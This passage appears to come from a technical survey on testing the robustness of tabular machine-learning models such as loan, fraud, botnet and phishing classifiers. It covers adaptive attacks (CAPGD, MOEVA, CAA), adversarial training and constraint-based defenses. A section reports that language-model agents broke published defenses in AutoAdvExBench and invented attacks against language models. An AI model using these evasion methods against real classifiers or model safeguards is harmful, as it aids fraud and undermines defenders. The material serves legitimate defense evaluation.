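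Randomness can also help an attacker who is allowed to try again. One of the thirteen defenses misclassified unaltered images 5 to 10 percent of the time. If a lender's system had a 10 percent chance of wrongly approving an application on each independent try, the chance of at least one approval in ten tries would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. The tester should therefore measure success on new random draws and state how many tries the attacker gets.

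### Raise the compute and run sanity checks

The tester then adds steps and attempts until the result stops changing. Against Ensemble Diversity, PGD leveled off at 250 steps. This shows only that more steps from the same starting point would not help, since repeated attempts and a second attack still removed the last 10 points of accuracy.

When an attack stops improving with more computation, the result is more convincing if other evidence supports it. Tramèr and colleagues could not bring the accuracy of one of the thirteen defenses close to zero. Doubling the steps and adding restarts lowered it by only one more point. Because the defense was also simple and showed no signs of gradient masking, they concluded that their estimate of its robustness was about right.

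Athalye and colleagues list five signs that an attack is failing because of masked gradients. Not all of them work for tables:

| Warning sign | Does it carry over to tables? |
|---|---|
| A one-step attack beats a many-step attack | Yes, for neural networks |
| A black-box attack beats a white-box attack | Partly, because feature constraints can have the same effect |
| An attack with no budget limit succeeds less than 100% of the time | Not directly, because the attacker can't edit some columns |
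| Random sampling finds adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses | Yes, for neural networks |
| A larger budget doesn't raise the success rate | Yes, unless the rules leave nothing more to change |

The second sign can appear without gradient masking. MoEvA2 far outperformed PGD on the undefended loan network because PGD ignored the rules that valid loan data must satisfy.

The third sign depends on the attacker's ability to turn any image into any other. If a loan applicant can't change the credit bureau's records, some applications may be impossible to flip. A tester can still check the attack code by letting it change every column by any amount. The attack could then copy an approved customer's whole row, so a success rate below 100 percent points to a fault in the attack.

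These checks are easy to misread. Verma and Swami trained a group of networks whose combined answers work like an error-correcting code. They reported almost 40 percent accuracy when every pixel could move by half its range, which is enough to turn any image plain gray. Accuracy fell as the attack budget grew, which they took as evidence against gradient masking. Tramèr and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion because accuracy never reached zero. They found a chain of functions in the defense's implementation that made the gradient numerically unstable. After removing it and repeating the attack several times, they cut robust accuracy at a normal budget from 57 percent to under 5 percent.

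### Count the worst case row by row

A tester who runs several attacks has to combine the results. Take 100 rows that the model classifies correctly. Attack A fools 40 of them and attack B fools 40, with 10 rows in common. The number of rows that at least one attack fools is

40 + 40 − 10 = 70,

so robust accuracy is 30 percent. Reporting the stronger attack alone would give 60 percent. The attacker only needs one attack to work on a given row, and can choose a different one for each.

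Calculating the overlap between two attacks requires row-level results. If a paper reports only that each attack succeeds on 40 percent of rows, the combined robust accuracy could be anywhere from 20 percent (no overlap) to 60 percent (complete overlap). AURORA's worst-case score uses the strongest attack for each aim, so it can also miss rows on which only a weaker attack succeeds.

The same logic saves computing time. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (Yao, Bielik and colleagues, 2021) runs attacks in sequence and chooses each new one for its results on the inputs that the earlier ones missed. An attack with a low overall success rate can be valuable if it succeeds on rows where all the others fail. For tables, a success should count only if the altered row is valid and within the same threat model.

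### What tables need instead of image tools

Most of these lessons apply to tables with little change, including the threat model, the search for the defense's crucial part, the averaging and the worst-case count, but the steps that rely on gradients often don't.

Categories are the simplest case. A tester can try every combination of options and run a numerical attack within each. Two loan terms and twelve loan purposes would require 24 runs. Ten columns with ten options each would require ten billion, so the tester would need a search that changes a few categories at a time.

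Decision trees are harder, because their gradient is zero almost everywhere. Averaging it over 20,000 nearby points, as in the attack on k-Winners-Take-All, would give zero again. The tester can average outputs instead. If F is the model's score and δ is random noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, then

∇E[F(x + δ)] = E[F(x + δ) · δ] / σ².

The right-hand side needs no gradient, but the noise must be wide enough to cross the trees' thresholds, or the attack will fail as ZOO did. For some tree ensembles, a solver can find the worst allowed change exactly.

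To handle feature constraints, a tester can subtract a penalty for broken rules from the attack's objective. Tramèr and colleagues warn that objectives with several terms are hard to optimize, and the weight on each term needs tuning. The tester can instead search only among rows that obey the rules. Athalye and colleagues did something similar for defenses with long chains of computation. They wrote the input as x = h(z), where h produces only suitable inputs, and searched over z. For a loan, z could hold the amount, interest rate and term, and h would calculate the installment. The attack then can't produce a mismatched installment, and the gradient passes through the formula. Rules that don't reduce to a formula still need a penalty or a search like MoEvA2.

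Query limits are more realistic in tests of tabular models than in most tests of image models. A lender can count applications and might stop considering them after the third. It makes sense to report two results, one for a white-box attack on a local copy with unlimited tries and one for an outsider limited to, say, ten applications. Carlini and colleagues note that robustness to white-box attacks implies robustness to black-box ones, but not the reverse. A defense that passes only the second test depends on the query limit, which an applicant might evade by using several identities.

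One advantage of tables is that they can be small enough for a tester to try every combination of values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, far too many for that. At the rounding lender, an applicant who changes only the amount and income within her 5 percent budget can produce three rounded amounts and six rounded incomes. The tester can try all 18 combinations and know for certain whether any of them works.

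### Automating the redesign

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". No single strategy would have broken all thirteen defenses. AutoAttack, the fixed package from Croce and Hein, had been run on four of them and only partially succeeded on two that Tramèr and colleagues broke completely. Tramèr and colleagues also argued informally that for any attack, someone can build a weak defense that happens to stop it.

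Yao and colleagues automated part of the work a year later. Their program searches through combinations of known attacks, objectives and replacements for awkward steps. Across 24 defenses, it found 3.0 to 50.8 percent more adversarial examples than AutoAttack on ten and did about as well or slightly better on the rest. *Automated Decision-based Adversarial Attacks* (2021) instead searched through small programs and discovered simple attacks that need only the model's final answer. Yao and colleagues thought a fully automated method could not yet invent a truly new attack.

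Language models made it possible for a program to read a defense's code and write an attack for it. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) collects 51 implementations of published image defenses and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. An agent breaks a defense if it cuts the defense's accuracy to less than half its accuracy on clean images. In the first version, from March 2025, the best agent on the published defenses, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, broke 11 of the 51. Another model broke 18 of the 24 simplified defenses.

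Much of the difficulty came from ordinary software problems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got only 31 of the 51 defenses to run in the required form, and no model broke any of the 16 that used an old version of the TensorFlow library. But the agents also struggled to adapt their attacks to the defenses, and they never found the right fix when a defense produced a misleading gradient.

The results improved quickly. In the version published that July, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that Claude Opus 4 broke 30 percent of the real defenses, while a combination of agents broke 37 percent of them and 87 percent of the simplified ones. AI agents have become much better at programming since, so these figures probably understate what they can do. *Auto-ART* still listed the gap between simplified and real defenses as an open problem in April 2026, but cited the March 2025 numbers. *Claudini*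 (2026) reports that an AI agent invented attack algorithms that beat existing ones against language models, which is close to what Yao and colleagues had thought out of reach.

Tramèr and colleagues still seem right that no fixed attack will work against every defense, but a person no longer always has to redesign the attack. An agent's failure to break a defense proves no more than a person's would. But the March 2025 runs cost only $0.51 to $3.74 per defense, which weakens the excuse that adaptive tests take too much of a researcher's time.

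*AutoAdvExBench* covers only images, where a program can easily check an attack by confirming that every pixel stays within the budget. A version for tables would also have to check every feature constraint. If the checker left out the installment formula, an agent could get credit for a loan application that any lender's software would reject.

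## Adversarial training under weak and strong attacks

Adversarial training is the defense that tabular studies test most often, and one of the few that held up when Athalye and colleagues attacked the image defenses of 2018. It changes only the model's weights and adds no rounding step or detector to work around, so an attacker has to find adversarial examples for the new weights. Attacks on tabular models differ greatly in how well they do this.

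### The min-max problem

Ordinary training chooses a model's weights θ to make its average loss on the training rows small. Adversarial training makes the loss small on the worst allowed version of each row:

min_θ E_(x,y) [ max_(δ ∈ Δ(x)) L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here L is the loss, E is the average over the training data, and Δ(x) is the set of changes to row x that stay within the budget and leave the row valid. The attacker tries to solve the maximization inside the brackets, and the defender tries to solve the minimization outside them.

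Nobody can find the worst allowed change to an input exactly for a large neural network, so developers run an attack, usually PGD, and train on the changes it finds. Suppose the worst allowed change to a loan application would raise the loss from 0.6 to 2.0, but a weak attack finds one that raises it only to 0.7. Training then lowers the loss on the change the attack found and may do nothing about the worst one. If a tester later uses the same weak attack, the model will look robust.

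*On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes full adversarial training, which takes roughly 8 to 10 times as much computing as normal training, from two methods that need less computing. Adversarial retraining attacks the finished model once, adds the results to the training data and trains again. It also works for decision trees. Adversarial fine-tuning starts with normal training and switches to adversarial examples for the last few passes through the data.

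### Why a re-run test can be enough

Re-running PGD against the lender that rounds its inputs failed because the attack ignored the rounding. Adversarial training adds no such step. A white-box attack on the retrained model computes its gradient from the defended weights, and a black-box search gets its scores from the defended model. Both attacks therefore already account for the defense, and the evaluator only needs to check whether they are strong enough.

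A network can learn gradient masking during adversarial training, and a gradient-free search is a good check for this.

Simonetto and colleagues showed in 2021 that measured robustness depends heavily on the strength of the attack. They retrained their loan network on adversarial examples from MoEvA2, the evolutionary search, and then attacked it with both MoEvA2 and constrained PGD (CPGD), a gradient attack. CPGD succeeded on 9.85 percent of loans before the retraining and 2.70 percent afterwards. MoEvA2 still succeeded on 85.20 percent, down from 97.48 percent, so a lender who saw only the CPGD result would wrongly think the network was nearly safe.

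Retraining on examples from CPGD, the weaker attack, was even less effective, and MoEvA2 then had a success rate of 94.90 percent. These figures somewhat understate the defense's strength, because the test attacks had four times the budget used to generate the training examples. Retraining on MoEvA2's examples did slow the search, which took about 100 generations to reach a success rate of 84 percent, compared with 12 on the undefended network.

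### From CPGD to CAPGD

CPGD adds the table's rules to the loss that PGD tries to raise. Each rule becomes a penalty that is zero when the row obeys the rule and grows as the row moves further from obeying it:

| Rule | Penalty |
|---|---|
| a ≤ b | max(0, a − b) |
| a = b | \|a − b\| |
| a must be one of several values | Distance to the nearest one |
| Both rule 1 and rule 2 | Sum of the two penalties |
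| Either rule 1 or rule 2 | The smaller penalty |

For credit data, Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Adaptive Attacks*, give the rule that a borrower's open accounts cannot outnumber their total accounts. A row with 12 open accounts and 10 in total would get a penalty of 2, before any scaling. CPGD then tries to raise

L′ = loss − sum of the penalties.

The gradients of the two parts of L′ often point in different directions. The CTU botnet data that Simonetto and colleagues use has 360 rules, so the gradient has 360 extra terms, some of which oppose each other. In 2021, CPGD produced no successful rows on this data.

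Another problem is that CPGD shrinks its steps on a fixed schedule, whether or not the attack is making progress. With the settings in the 2024 paper *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, the first of its ten steps is a tenth of the budget, the second a hundredth, the third a thousandth, and so on. If the attack scales each gradient to length one, as is usual for straight-line distance, the ten steps together cover only about 11 percent of the budget. The tests of Ensemble Diversity had a milder version of this problem.

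CAPGD, which Simonetto and colleagues introduced in that paper, makes four changes:

- **Step size.** The first step is twice the budget. At each checkpoint, the attack halves the step if fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint raised L′. It also halves it if the best value of L′ has stalled and the step is the same as at the last checkpoint.
- **Momentum.** Each move is 75 percent of the new step plus 25 percent of the previous move, which helps the attack get past small bumps.
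- **Repair.** After every step, the attack recalculates any column that an equation determines, such as the installment on a loan.
- **Restarts.** The attack runs once from the original row and once from a random point within the budget.

In symbols, with P pulling a row back inside the budget and R making the repair,

z = P(x_k + η∇L′(x_k))

x_(k+1) = R(P(x_k + 0.75(z − x_k) + 0.25(x_k − x_(k−1)))).

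The change that matters most depends on the data. Against one loan network, removing the repair raised robust accuracy from 6.3 to 30.4 percent. On phishing data, removing it made almost no difference, presumably because few of that dataset's rules are equations. Fixing the step size instead of adapting it weakened the attack on both datasets.

### What the weak attacks missed

Simonetto and colleagues tested the attacks on four datasets: phishing web addresses, the Lending Club loans, botnet traffic, and the survival of patients in intensive care. They trained five kinds of neural network on each, called TabTransformer, RLN, VIME, STG and TabNet, and allowed a straight-line distance of 0.5. They attacked only the class that someone would want to disguise, such as phishing addresses or bad loans. (For intensive care, this was the patients who died, where it's harder to imagine an attacker.)

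The phishing data has 63 features and 14 rules. For example, a hostname can't be longer than the whole address. TabTransformer, which uses the attention mechanism familiar from language models, recognized 93.6 percent of the phishing addresses. Under attack it scored as follows:

| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| No attack | 93.6% |
| LowProFool | 93.6% |
| CPGD | 91.9% |
| CAPGD | 10.9% |

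All three attacks had full access to the same network. LowProFool ran for 20,000 steps, while CAPGD ran for ten from each starting point. A developer who had tested with only the first two attacks could have reported that an undefended model was robust.

The scoring contributes to this because it counts an invalid row as a correct answer. A tester can check for this effect by reporting how many attacked rows were valid.

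Across all the networks, CAPGD succeeded on 6,597 rows where both of the other gradient attacks failed. Those two attacks together succeeded on 135 rows, and CAPGD succeeded on all of those too.

### MOEVA and CAA

MOEVA is the later name for MoEvA2. It keeps a population of candidate rows, which all start as copies of the original row because that row satisfies the rules. In each generation, it picks pairs of rows, swaps blocks of columns between them to make new rows, and randomly changes some of the values the attacker can edit.

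The search scores every row on the probability the model gives to the true class, the distance from the original, and the total penalty for broken rules. It first keeps rows that no other row beats on all three scores, then fills the remaining places with rows that keep the population varied. It can therefore keep both a row that the model misclassifies but that breaks a rule and a row that obeys every rule but that the model still classifies correctly, and perhaps combine them later.

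By default, MOEVA creates 100 new rows in each of 100 generations, which takes about 10,000 model queries per attacked row. It needs only the model's probabilities, so it also works on decision trees. But a lender that limits the number of applications would stop it almost immediately unless the attacker had a copy of the model.

Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA) runs CAPGD first, then MOEVA on the rows where CAPGD failed. A row counts as broken if either attack succeeds, so CAA measures the worst case for each row, as a tester should. The attacks complement each other well. In a comparison of CAPGD, MOEVA and a graph search called BF\*, CAPGD was the only attack to succeed on 477 rows, and MOEVA the only one on 953.

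On the phishing TabTransformer, CAPGD took about 1 second. MOEVA took 75 seconds and left 18.2 percent robust accuracy, while CAA took 17 seconds and left 8.9 percent. In 19 of the 20 combinations of data and network, no single attack beat CAA. In the other one, BF\* did slightly better.

### A network that fell from 94 percent to zero

The botnet data shows why a tester needs more than one kind of attack. CAPGD had no effect on any of the five networks. MOEVA with its default settings broke TabNet completely, did serious damage to VIME, and barely touched the rest. CAA's results were identical to MOEVA's, since CAPGD contributed nothing. Simonetto and colleagues then gave the search ten times as many generations:

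| Network | No attack | CAPGD | CAA, 100 generations | CAA, 1,000 generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.1% |
| RLN | 97.8% | 97.8% | 94.0% | 0.0% |
| VIME | 95.1% | 95.1% | 40.8% | 0.2% |
| STG | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| TabNet | 96.1% | 96.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

RLN looked robust at 94.0 percent when the attack searched for 100 generations, but doubling the search to 200 generations brought it down to 24.1 percent. Increasing the perturbation budget tenfold did not expose this weakness, as RLN stayed at 94.0 percent when the search was kept at 100 generations.

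TabTransformer and STG may be robust on this data. The attacker can't edit 324 of the 756 columns, so a network that relied mainly on those would be hard to fool even with a longer search. But RLN also looked robust until the search ran for longer, and no certificate rules out the same outcome for these two models.

### Results after adversarial training

Simonetto and colleagues next trained all five kinds of network on PGD examples and ran CAA against them. This is a better test than those in FENCE and A2PM, where the same attack generated both the training and the test examples. The table gives robust accuracy under CAA before and after adversarial training, in percent:

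| Network | Phishing | Loans | Botnet | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 8.9 → 56.7 | 7.9 → 70.3 | 95.3 → 95.3 | 45.9 → 65.1 |
| RLN | 10.8 → 56.2 | 0.0 → 63.0 | 94.0 → 97.1 | 60.9 → 66.6 |
| VIME | 49.5 → 69.8 | 2.4 → 10.4 | 40.8 → 94.0 | 50.3 → 52.1 |
| STG | 58.0 → 90.0 | 53.6 → 12.1 | 95.3 → 95.1 | 63.8 → 45.2 |
| TabNet | 11.0 → 91.8 | 0.4 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.2 | 5.3 → 58.4 |

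Adversarial training clearly helps some networks. On the loan data, it raised RLN's robust accuracy from zero to 63.0 percent, compared with 69.5 percent accuracy without an attack. VIME gained only eight points on the same data. The botnet RLN's gain from 94.0 to 97.1 percent is almost meaningless, because the search that produced the 94.0 percent figure was too short.

Some of the other numbers are also misleading, because they cover only the class under attack. They measure the share of phishing addresses or bad loans that the network still catches, so a network that labeled every address as phishing would score 100 percent under any attack.

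*TabularBench*, the 2024 benchmark by Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy that builds on this work, publishes results for both classes. The adversarially trained phishing TabNet has the highest robust accuracy in its column, at 91.8 percent, but its accuracy over all addresses without an attack is 70.0 percent. Since half the addresses are legitimate, it must be flagging about 59 percent of the legitimate ones. The intensive-care TabNet, which appears to improve from 5.3 to 58.4 percent, predicts death for about 98 percent of the patients who survived.

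The opposite happened to STG on the loans. After adversarial training, it caught fewer than one in five bad loans even without an attack. But it still ranked borrowers nearly as well as before. The chance that it gave a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk than a randomly chosen good borrower was 68 percent, down from 71. Most of the drop in bad loans caught came from a badly placed cut-off, which a lender could move. The robust accuracy of 12.1 percent is therefore a poor measure of how this network would perform with a sensible cut-off.

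Setting every network to the same false-alarm rate before attacking it would make the comparison fairer. The TabTransformer and RLN results on phishing would probably still hold, because those networks' false-alarm rates rose by only two or three points.

### TabularBench and synthetic data

*TabularBench* covers more than 200 networks and five use cases, adding Windows malware to the four datasets above. Its seven defenses are all variations on adversarial training and synthetic data. For most of them, a generator trained on real rows produces 100 times as many synthetic ones. Each training batch contains equal numbers of real and synthetic rows, and developers make adversarial examples from both. A simpler method, CutMix, builds a new row by taking half its features from one real row and half from another of the same class. CAA attacks only real rows.

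Synthetic data changes which network looks best. These are the robust accuracies of adversarially trained loan networks under CAA, with no synthetic data and with three of the generators (TabNet is missing because it labeled almost every loan the same way):

| Network | None | CTGAN | TVAE | GOGGLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 70.3% | 78.5% | 66.5% | 60.5% |
| RLN | 63.0% | 54.3% | 64.3% | 32.0% |
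| STG | 12.1% | 81.2% | 67.8% | 68.2% |
| VIME | 10.4% | 76.8% | 66.1% | 53.2% |

RLN drops from second place without synthetic data to last with CTGAN, while STG rises from third to first. The cut-off problem affects this table too. The three networks that score highest with CTGAN each reject more than half of the borrowers who would have repaid. VIME's improvement with TVAE is more convincing, because its robust accuracy rose from 10.4 to 66.1 percent while the share of good borrowers it rejected rose only from about 35 to 39 percent.

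CutMix, the simplest generator, came first most often, in 7 of 20 combinations of data and network. In four others, adversarial training did better without synthetic data.

The benchmark also compares CAA with a version that ignores the rules relating columns to each other. On the phishing data, without any defense, the two attacks give very different rankings:

| Network | Attack that ignores the rules | CAA |
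|---|---|---|
| RLN | 90.1% | 10.8% |
| TabTransformer | 82.5% | 8.9% |
| STG | 59.6% | 58.0% |
| VIME | 53.3% | 49.5% |
| TabNet | 29.9% | 11.0% |

Choosing a network by the first column would mean picking RLN, which CAA breaks on nearly nine rows in ten. After adversarial training, accuracies under the two attacks differ by only a few points on this data. On the loans, the attack that ignores the rules leaves essentially every network's accuracy unchanged, with or without a defense, most likely because it can't produce a matching installment. The two results are therefore close only when CAA also does little damage. The adversarially trained TabTransformer, for example, has an accuracy of 73.9 percent under the attack that ignores the rules and 70.3 percent under CAA, while the adversarially trained VIME falls from 65.5 to 10.4 percent.

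All the malware networks scored above 90 percent under CAA, even without a defense, and Simonetto and colleagues call them completely robust. Given what happened to RLN, I would say at most that they are completely robust to CAA at this budget.

The malware data has 24,222 features, which makes any search slow. In 2021, MoEvA2 used valid rows to fool a random forest trained on this data 39.30 percent of the time.

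*TabularBench* has a public leaderboard that accepts new models and defenses, so its rankings may have moved since the 2024 paper.

### Is one fixed attack enough?

CAA attacks every model in the benchmark with the same settings. Simonetto and colleagues list the lack of adaptive attacks as a limitation and invite others to contribute them. They leave out other types of defense, arguing that only adversarial training is reliable.

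A fixed attack is a reasonable starting point for this family of defenses. Training on synthetic data and adversarial examples changes only the model's weights, and CAA uses the defended weights, so the tester doesn't have to redesign the attack's structure. The tester does have to check that the attack's settings are strong enough for each model.

The published results contain a clear sign that they sometimes aren't. Here is robust accuracy for the undefended loan STG as the perturbation budget grows:

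| Budget | Robust accuracy under CAA |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 59.5% |
| 0.5 | 53.6% |
| 1 | 38.5% |
| 5 | 48.9% |

True robust accuracy can't rise with the budget, because every change within a distance of 1 is also within a distance of 5. At the largest budget, CAA must therefore have missed adversarial examples for at least 10 percent of the rows. Accuracy that rises with the budget is one of the warning signs on Athalye and colleagues' list, and here it suggests that CAA's search is less effective in a larger space.

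Increasing CAPGD, the gradient part of the attack, from 10 to 100 steps never lowered robust accuracy by more than about four points. Longer searches had a larger effect. On phishing, a search of 1,000 generations lowered the undefended VIME's robust accuracy from 49.5 to 28.5 percent.

*TabularBench* repeats these checks on its best defended networks. On phishing, the networks trained with both adversarial examples and synthetic data stayed robust under longer attacks. With a budget of 5, TabNet stayed above 40 percent with synthetic data and fell to zero without it. These checks give better evidence than a single score at the default settings, and a leaderboard could require them by accepting a score only when adding more steps and generations no longer changes it.

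A fixed attack like CAA would not be enough to test a defense that adds a detector or processes the input, because the attack's objective would not include the detector or the processing step.

### Training on rows that could not exist

PGD's examples usually break the rules of a table, yet training on them protected several of the networks above. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues studied when this works. Training on PGD's examples instead of realistic ones would save a lot of computing. Against botnet detectors, PGD took 0.12 seconds per example, while FENCE, which obeys the rules, took 0.95. Against malware detectors, PGD took 0.002 seconds, compared with 45.3 for AIMED, an attack that edits real program files and runs them in a sandbox to check that they still work.

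In botnet detection, training on PGD examples, which take little compute to generate, raised robust accuracy under FENCE from 0 to 100 percent on traffic from one botnet, and from 84.85 and 70.84 percent to 100 percent on two others, even though none of the PGD examples was valid. Training on FENCE's own examples did no better. FENCE was the only attack in this test, so the 100 percent is an upper bound on robust accuracy.

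For malware, they didn't work at all. The model was a random forest, which they retrained on 1,500 examples from each attack:

| Retrained on examples from | Robust accuracy under AIMED |
|---|---|
| No attack | 76.25% |
| PGD | 76.83% |
| MoEvA2 without the rules | 75.35% |
| MoEvA2 with the rules | 75.75% |
| AIMED | 95.24% |

Using four times as many of the examples that take little compute to generate made no difference. MoEvA2 didn't help even when its rows satisfied every known constraint. A row can satisfy these constraints and still not correspond to any working program, or at least not to one that AIMED would produce.

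Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the contrast by comparing the changes each attack made. They measured direction with cosine similarity, which is 1 for changes in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. PGD's changes to botnet traffic had an average similarity of 0.88 to 0.97 with FENCE's. In the traffic the researchers examined most closely, both attacks made their largest change to the same feature, the number of bytes sent through port 443. For malware, the similarity between PGD's and AIMED's changes was only 0.39, and AIMED moved files much further from the originals than PGD did.

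This explanation suggests generating a few realistic examples before training on unrealistic ones, and comparing the two sets by the direction and size of the changes and by which features were changed. The explanation is plausible but not established, since it rests on only two tabular cases.

### Carrying a change through to the engineered features

Fraud models pose a further difficulty because a fraudster controls the raw transaction, but the model mostly sees features that the bank computes from it, such as the number of payments on a card in the last 24 hours. Raising that count from 5 to 12 would require moving seven other payments into the same 24 hours, which would change their features too.

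*Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation* (Melo, Bravo and colleagues, 2023) describes a method from Feedzai, a fraud-detection company. The attack changes only the raw transaction, and the system then updates the engineered features. Some of these updates are exact. For example, if spending on a card over the last hour totals $1,200, including the current payment of $100, and the attacker cuts that payment to $50, the new total is $1,150.

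Changes of time are harder to handle, because they alter which payments fall inside the window. For busy groups, such as all the payments to a large shop, the system looks up the average value for the new hour. For small groups, such as one card's payments, it uses regression models trained on transactions that the researchers had shifted by between a minute and a week. The researchers dropped the features that these models predicted badly.

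The budget is also more realistic than a distance between rows. After interviewing fraud experts, Melo and colleagues gave each action a cost, with a total of 100 for doing everything:

| Action | Cost |
|---|---|
| Hide the network address | 3 |
| Fake the location | 4 |
| Shift the time by up to a week | Up to 18 |
| Change the amount | Up to 26 |
| Use a new card number with the same other details | 33 |
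| Switch to a completely different card | 49 |

They call the values illustrative, but even rough costs say more about a fraudster than a straight-line distance of 0.5 does.

The model was an ensemble of decision trees, trained on part of a dataset of about 34 million online card payments. The attack was a greedy search that tried many values for every raw feature, kept the one change that lowered the fraud score most, and repeated. During training, the researchers attacked a share of the fraudulent payments, added trees to handle them, and attacked the updated model again.

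The study measured how well the model ranked fraud above honest payments while flagging at most 1 percent of the honest ones. A model can't score well on this measure by flagging everything, so it avoids the problem with TabNet. Adversarial training prevented a drop of about 30 percent under moderate attacks. Under the most aggressive attacks, the undefended model did no better than guessing. When there was no attack, adversarial training lowered the score by 4 to 7 percent.

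Melo and colleagues say that the model generalizes well to new attacks. The attacks were new in that they searched again on each trained model, which makes this a re-run test. But training and testing used the same greedy search, and a different method might find changes that it misses. The estimated features also add some uncertainty, because a real payment might produce slightly different values and a different score. A tester could check this by recomputing every feature of the successful attacks exactly from the altered payment history and counting how many still succeed.

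## Extra columns that expose tampering: a defense that depends on what the attacker knows

In Feedzai's fraud model, changing a payment also changes the features the bank computes from it. Constraint augmentation, which Simonetto and colleagues proposed in 2021, adds computed features on purpose, so that an attacker who edits a row has more columns to keep consistent. The protection depends on who fills in the new columns.

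### The XOR rule

The defender picks two features, x₁ and x₂, and calculates their averages over the training data, m₁ and m₂. The new column is

c(x) = (x₁ ≥ m₁) XOR (x₂ ≥ m₂),

where XOR, or "exclusive or", gives 1 when exactly one of the two statements is true and 0 otherwise. The defender trains the model on the old and new columns together, and adds the rule that the new column must equal c(x). Every clean row obeys the rule, because the defender calculated the column from that row.

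XOR has no useful gradient, so an attack like PGD can't use the gradient to keep the column correct. The column's correct value also flips whenever only one of the two features crosses its average. With AND, it would stay at 0 if the other feature was below average.

Simonetto and colleagues rank the features that an attacker can edit by importance, using approximate Shapley values, which estimate how much each feature contributes to a prediction. They pair the top few with one another, keeping the number of pairs below a quarter of the number of features. For the 47 loan features, this gives five features and ten new columns. An attacker who moves k of the five across their averages must also change k(5 − k) of the new columns, so moving one feature requires four more changes.

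### One new column at the lender

Suppose the lender adds one such column, and that the average loan is $9,900 and the average income $50,000. The applicant from the first example asks for $10,000 and reports $48,200. Only the amount is above average, so her column is 1. Here are three ways to alter her row, with the installment always adjusted to match:

| Amount | Income | Column in the row | Correct value | Result of the check |
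|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $48,200 | 1 | 1 | Passes |
| $9,800 | $48,200 | 1 | 0 | Fails |
| $9,800 | $48,200 | 0 | 0 | Passes |
| $9,800 | $50,100 | 1 | 1 | Passes |

In the second row, the attack lowers the amount but leaves the extra column unchanged. A program that recalculates the column would reject this row. Without such a check, the model would receive a combination of values that never occurred in training, and its answer could be right or wrong.

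In the third row, the attack also updates the column. The row is valid, but two of the model's inputs have now changed. If the model associates a 0 in this column with more defaults, its estimate might be 0.51 instead of 0.49, and the lender would still turn her down. If it associates a 0 with fewer defaults, the change helps her.

The column misses a lot of tampering. The fourth row passes even if the attacker doesn't know about the column, because both features crossed their averages. A loan of $9,950 would also pass, because neither feature would cross its average.

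### What happened in the experiments

Simonetto and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew about the new features and the new rules. They ran their two attacks, CPGD and MoEvA2, with the extra rules added to the list that a valid row must satisfy. On the loan network, CPGD's success rate fell from 9.85 percent to zero. MoEvA2 had the following success rates, in percent:

| Model | No defense | New columns | Adversarial retraining | Both |
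|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, neural network | 97.48 | 80.43 | 82.00 | 77.23 |
| Botnet, neural network | 100.00 | 0.00 | 0.80 | Not tested |
| Loans, random forest | 41.51 | 19.73 | 3.90 | 0.77 |
| Botnet, random forest | 5.41 | 6.63 | 4.67 | 4.67 |
| Malware, random forest | 39.30 | 28.52 | 37.69 | 28.98 |
| Phishing, random forest | 31.89 | 20.99 | 22.14 | 15.94 |

(The paper also gives the combined loan figure as 77.43. Its 82.00 percent for retraining comes from about three times as many adversarial examples as the 85.20 percent in the previous section.)

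The new columns lowered the attack success rate on five of the six models, and Simonetto and colleagues report that performance on clean data stayed similar. They call the defense as effective as adversarial retraining. That is about right for the loan network, but retraining did far better on the loan forest.

The attacker had the knowledge that an adaptive test requires, but this was still a re-run test because the attacks searched for rows in the same way as before.

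One reason to doubt that the zero success rate on the botnet network means much is that the search may have been too short. Against the undefended botnet network, MoEvA2 succeeded on 12.92 percent of rows after 100 generations and 99.48 percent after 500. Stopping at 100 would have made the undefended network look fairly robust. With the new columns, the success rate was zero after 1,000 generations, but a search with many more rules to satisfy may need longer.

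The other reason is the distance limit. The paper doesn't say how the limit treats the new columns, but its definition of distance covers the whole row that the model receives. If the new columns count, flipping one moves the row a distance of 1. On the loan data, one crossing flips four columns, a distance of √4 = 2, which is ten times the budget of 0.2. The botnet data has 756 features, so the same method pairs up 19 of them and adds 171 columns. One crossing then flips 18 columns, a distance of √18 ≈ 4.24, which is just over the budget of 4.

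On that reading, the attack could not have moved any of the chosen features across its average unless it moved all of them at once. A real applicant whose loan is just above the average can cross it by asking for a dollar less. Part of the measured protection could therefore come from a tighter budget that no real attacker would face. Repeating the test with distance measured only over the original columns would show whether it does.

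On the loan network with the new columns, MoEvA2 found a valid row within the budget for every loan and, ignoring the validity rules, a misclassified row for 93.33 percent of them. It found a row that was both valid and misclassified for only 80.43 percent. For the remaining loans, either no such row exists or the search missed it, and we can't determine which by re-running the test.

### Who fills in the column?

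When a loan applicant fills in a form, the lender's software calculates the features, so she cannot submit a wrong value for the XOR column. Simonetto and colleagues note that any row generated from a real object satisfies all the rules by construction, and this applies to the new rule too. The check would never fail at such a lender, however much the applicant lied about her income.

The rule can only catch someone who edits the finished row. This might happen if a broker's software calculated the features and sent the lender the result. Combining the two kinds of access with the two levels of knowledge gives four cases:

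| | Attacker doesn't know the rule | Attacker knows the rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Edits the finished row** | The check catches some of the changes | The attacker updates the columns, and the check finds nothing |
| **Edits only the raw inputs** | The columns update themselves, but the attacker may misjudge the model's answer | The columns update themselves, and the attacker can predict the answer |

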